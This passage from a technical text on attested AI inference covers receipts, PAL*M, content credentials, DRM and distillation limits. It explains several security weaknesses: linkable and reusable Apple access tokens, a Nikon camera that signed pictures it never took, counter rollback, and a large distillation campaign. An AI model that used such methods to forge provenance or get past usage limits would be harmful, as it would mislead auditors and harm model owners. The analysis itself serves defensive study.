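Outside researchers have partly checked Apple's design. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that it follows the published protocol. However, a value stored with the supposedly unlinkable access tokens could let the server handling a request link it to others from the same device. Apple publishes the server software as binaries, but researchers cannot reproduce the builds from source code.

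### Receipts for individual answers

In an encrypted session, the user can tell that an answer came from the TEE but cannot prove this to anyone else. Both sides have the reply key, so the user could have written and encrypted the answer themselves.

An inference receipt solves this with a signature. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a format for such receipts. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that the IETF has not adopted as a standard. The July 2026 version expires in January 2027. In simplified form, a receipt is:

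receipt = Sign(receipt key, H(model) || H(prompt) || H(answer) || H(attestation report) || time || nonce)

The program in the TEE generates the receipt key and puts the public half in its attestation report. It uses the key only for receipts, so nobody can get a receipt signed by passing it off as some other kind of data. A full receipt also includes the software measurements and a unique number, and is usually under a kilobyte.

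Suppose an insurer uses a model to summarize a patient's medical file, and the patient later disputes the summary. An auditor can check the attestation report, confirm that it contains the receipt key, and use that key to verify the receipt's signature. The auditor then hashes the file and the summary and compares the results with the hashes in the receipt. If anyone has changed a single word of the summary, its hash will not match. The auditor can also check whether the model hash in the receipt matches the model that the insurer claims to use.

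The signature proves that the program produced these statements, but not that they are true. A malicious program could sign the hash of a model it never ran. The auditor therefore needs to use the measurements and an audit of the source code to confirm that the program hashes the data it actually processes.

Even when a program works as intended, its receipt doesn't prove everything an auditor may need to know. The model hash identifies the weight files, but the server may run a compressed or otherwise altered version of them. The attestation report usually dates from when the program started, not when it produced the answer. Only the person who chose the nonce can use it to confirm that a receipt is fresh, so a later auditor has to rely on the program's clock. The auditor also cannot tell whether the insurer has withheld other receipts. A public log could date receipts independently, but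 it would not reveal a receipt that nobody submitted.

The format supports Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX but not GPUs. A receipt from a server with an H100 therefore does not show whether the GPU was in confidential mode, even though the GPU did most of the computation. Tsyrulnikov requires users to verify the GPU separately.

Another Internet-Draft, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026; this version expired in October 2026), proposes a longer chain of signatures. The developer signs records of the training data, the weights and the deployment, and each record contains the hash of the previous one. The server then signs every answer with a key named in the deployment record. One purpose is to expose providers that secretly switch customers to a cheaper model. A provider that controls the signing key could still lie about which model it ran, so the chain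 needs hardware attestation to be convincing on this point.

### PAL\*M and Laminator

A customer may also want evidence about the model itself, such as how it was trained or how accurate it is. *Laminator* (2024) uses Intel SGX to provide this evidence for small models. A script inside an enclave carries out a task, hashes its inputs and outputs, and puts the result in a signed SGX report. Separate enclaves describe datasets, train models, test them and answer queries.

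A customer can combine these reports. If one shows that the model with hash m scored 90% on a known test, and another shows that the same model gave a particular answer, the customer knows the answer came from a model with that score. Neither the developer nor the customer has to reveal the weights.

Laminator runs only on the main processor and does all its computation inside an enclave, which makes it impractical for language models. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to large generative models, using a TDX virtual machine and an H100 GPU. For a single answer, it hashes the query, the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the reply, then adds the GPU's attestation and binds all of this to a TDX quote. For a conversation, it also hashes the earlier questions and answers.

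Training data posed a harder problem, because a large dataset stays on an ordinary disk and the training program reads its records in random order. The host could change a record after the program had hashed the dataset but before it used that record. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the hashes together:

dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × h(record 3, 3) × … modulo a large prime

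The order in which the hashes are multiplied does not affect the result. Suppose three records have the hashes 30, 40 and 50, and the prime is 101. Dividing their product by 101 leaves a remainder of 6. If the host swaps the second record for one with the hash 41, the remainder is 92. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so the host cannot secretly supply one record in place of another.

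The next table compares times with and without PAL\*M on the same TDX machine, so the difference between them excludes the overhead of the TEE itself. The dataset was on disk for training, fine-tuning and preprocessing.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer proof, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Conversation of 50 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
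| Conversation of 50 prompts, Gemma 3 4B | 471.2 s | 489.7 s | 4% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Preprocessing 1% of a book collection | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues calculate overhead by dividing the extra time by the total that includes it, which gives 66% for the single-answer proof. They report overhead below 11% for common tasks, although their figure for the Llama conversation is 11.4%.

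Proving a single answer is slow mostly because the program has to hash the 15-gigabyte model. In a conversation, it hashes the model once for 50 answers, so the extra time per answer is shorter. Preprocessing is slow because hashing each record takes about 2.5 milliseconds, more than half as long as processing it.

The researchers used a formal verification tool to check that an attacker who controls the host cannot forge or replay the evidence. The proof assumes that TDX protects its keys. It does not cover physical attacks, although such attacks had already exposed these keys on real servers.

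### Signing keys in cameras and phones

Pictures more often carry a signature in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The signed record, called Content Credentials, contains a hash of the picture and statements about it, such as which camera took it, how someone edited it, or that an AI system generated it.

A camera has to carry its signing key, whereas an AI company can keep its key in a data centre. Anyone who extracted the camera's key could use it to sign fake photographs on a computer. Leica's M11-P, released in 2023, therefore has a dedicated security chip for its credentials. Google's Pixel 10 phones generate their keys in a security chip called the Titan M2. Before certifying a key, Google checks an attestation that the key is in the chip and belongs to the genuine camera app. The phone uses each key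 for only one picture, so that nobody can link a photographer's pictures through their certificates.

A camera can protect its signing key and still sign images it should not. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in August 2025. The next month, a photographer showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine a new exposure with an existing picture that had no credentials, and sign the result as its own photograph. If the new exposure was blank, the existing picture could pass as a new one. Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued.

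The photographer got the camera to produce a valid signature for a picture it had not taken, without stealing a key or breaking the encryption. Nikon had to withdraw trust from both genuine photographs and forgeries because they had the same kind of certificate.

A camera without this flaw would still sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. Sony's cameras can record depth information, which helps reveal a flat screen, but no sensor can detect whether people staged the scene. A caption can also give the wrong place or date for a genuine photograph. The signature is evidence of where a picture came from, but viewers still have to judge whether it shows what someone claims. Similarly, the insurer's receipt could prove that a particular model wrote a summary even if the summary is wrong.

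Signatures are also easy to remove. Content Credentials are usually stored in the picture's file, and a screenshot does not copy them. Many websites delete them when they compress an upload. The picture then looks like one that was never signed, and since most pictures never were, a missing signature proves nothing about where the picture came from.

A news photographer who keeps the original file can show its signature to an editor, but someone who wants to pass off an AI-generated picture as real will remove the record that identifies it as AI-generated. A watermark hidden in the picture can survive some copying and point to a stored copy of the record, though a determined forger may be able to damage the watermark too.

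### DRM for generated video, text and images

A company can protect a generated video with the same DRM that streaming services use. A program in the TEE compresses the frames and encrypts them before they leave it. All viewers of a film usually share one content key, but a video made for one customer can have its own, so a leaked key would expose only that video.

This could suit a studio that wants to show unreleased scenes to a few reviewers. However, software-only devices still expose the picture, DReaMcatcher can record the sound on a PC, and anyone can film the screen. Many customers also want to edit or publish the videos they generate, which they cannot do if the decrypted video never leaves the secure video path.

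Browsers' standard DRM interface handles video and audio but not text or still images. A service could display an image as a frame of protected video, which would block ordinary screenshots. The viewer could still photograph the screen with another phone, though the copy would be of lower quality. Text can be copied exactly by retyping it.

Business software often sends a prompt to a model and uses the answer without showing it on a screen, for example to fill in a form or write code. The software therefore needs the answer in readable form. Once it has that, only contracts and copyright law limit what the business does with the answer.

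### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can use a model's answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. The competitor sends the model a large set of prompts and trains its own model to give similar answers. The copy will have different weights and may have a different architecture, but it can learn much of what the original can do.

A TEE does not prevent this, because each query is a normal use of the service and the weights never leave the hardware. Receipts would even help the competitor by proving that purchased training data came from the original model.

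Sharif reports that three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to extract the abilities of a leading model, in a campaign that became public in February 2026. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 would not have stopped the typical account.

Limits meant to protect weights do not help much either. RAND's example limit for a 140-gigabyte model allows seven gigabytes of output a year. If an answer averages 2,000 bytes, that is enough for 3.5 million answers, which could make a useful training set.

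Before choosing each token, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each score takes two bytes, a full set of scores takes 200,000 bytes, while 17 bits are enough to identify the chosen token. If the model's owner returns these scores with the text, a copy trained on them can learn more from each query, because they show how the model ranked all the alternatives. The owner can therefore make distillation less efficient by returning only the text.

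### Limits and monitoring inside the TEE

Some customers have good reasons to ask for scores or other internal data, for example to measure how confident a model is. *Beyond Attestation*, a September Internet-Draft (Das, 2026), proposes a way to ration this information. It describes an architecture but does not define a protocol or a chip design.

The model calculates the scores inside protected hardware. A control program then checks who requested them, where they will go and how much data the customer has already received. If every check passes, the program deducts the new amount from the customer's allowance and then releases the scores; otherwise, it releases nothing.

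The record of the allowance has to survive restarts. Otherwise, the machine's operator could restore an old copy of the virtual machine and get the full allowance back, much as an attacker can reset the count of wrong PINs in a firmware TPM. The same check has to cover every other way data can leave, including debugging tools, logs and direct transfers between devices. Das concedes that customers can still train a model on the ordinary answers they are allowed to collect.

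For ordinary answers, providers can look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of accounts asking systematic questions about the same subjects. This conflicts with private inference, in which the provider cannot read the prompts. A monitoring program inside the TEE could read them and refuse suspicious requests, but any warning it sent out would reveal something about a user's prompts. Meta allows models in its service to classify their inputs but hides even the amount of data sent to those models, so that its staff cannot infer the result.

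A private service also makes it harder to link accounts that work together, because it is designed to hide who sent each request. Apple's service limits use without identifying the user by giving each device a restricted supply of anonymous single-use tokens. In tests, Dittmar and colleagues could use the same token between two and five times before it stopped working, so the real limit was looser than the design implied.

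When the model runs on a customer's premises, the owner may not see any queries, so only the program in the TEE can count them. The program could report just the total to the owner and stop at an agreed number. This limit is easier to enforce than one on a public website, because the customer has signed a contract and cannot open thousands of false accounts. But the customer has physical access to the server and, with the right equipment, could restore an old value of the counter in memory.

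An enforced usage limit makes a copy of the model less accurate, as the estimate by Cheng and colleagues for OML implies, but does not prevent copying. The owner has to set the limit high enough for honest customers to do their work, and a competitor can buy the same allowance.
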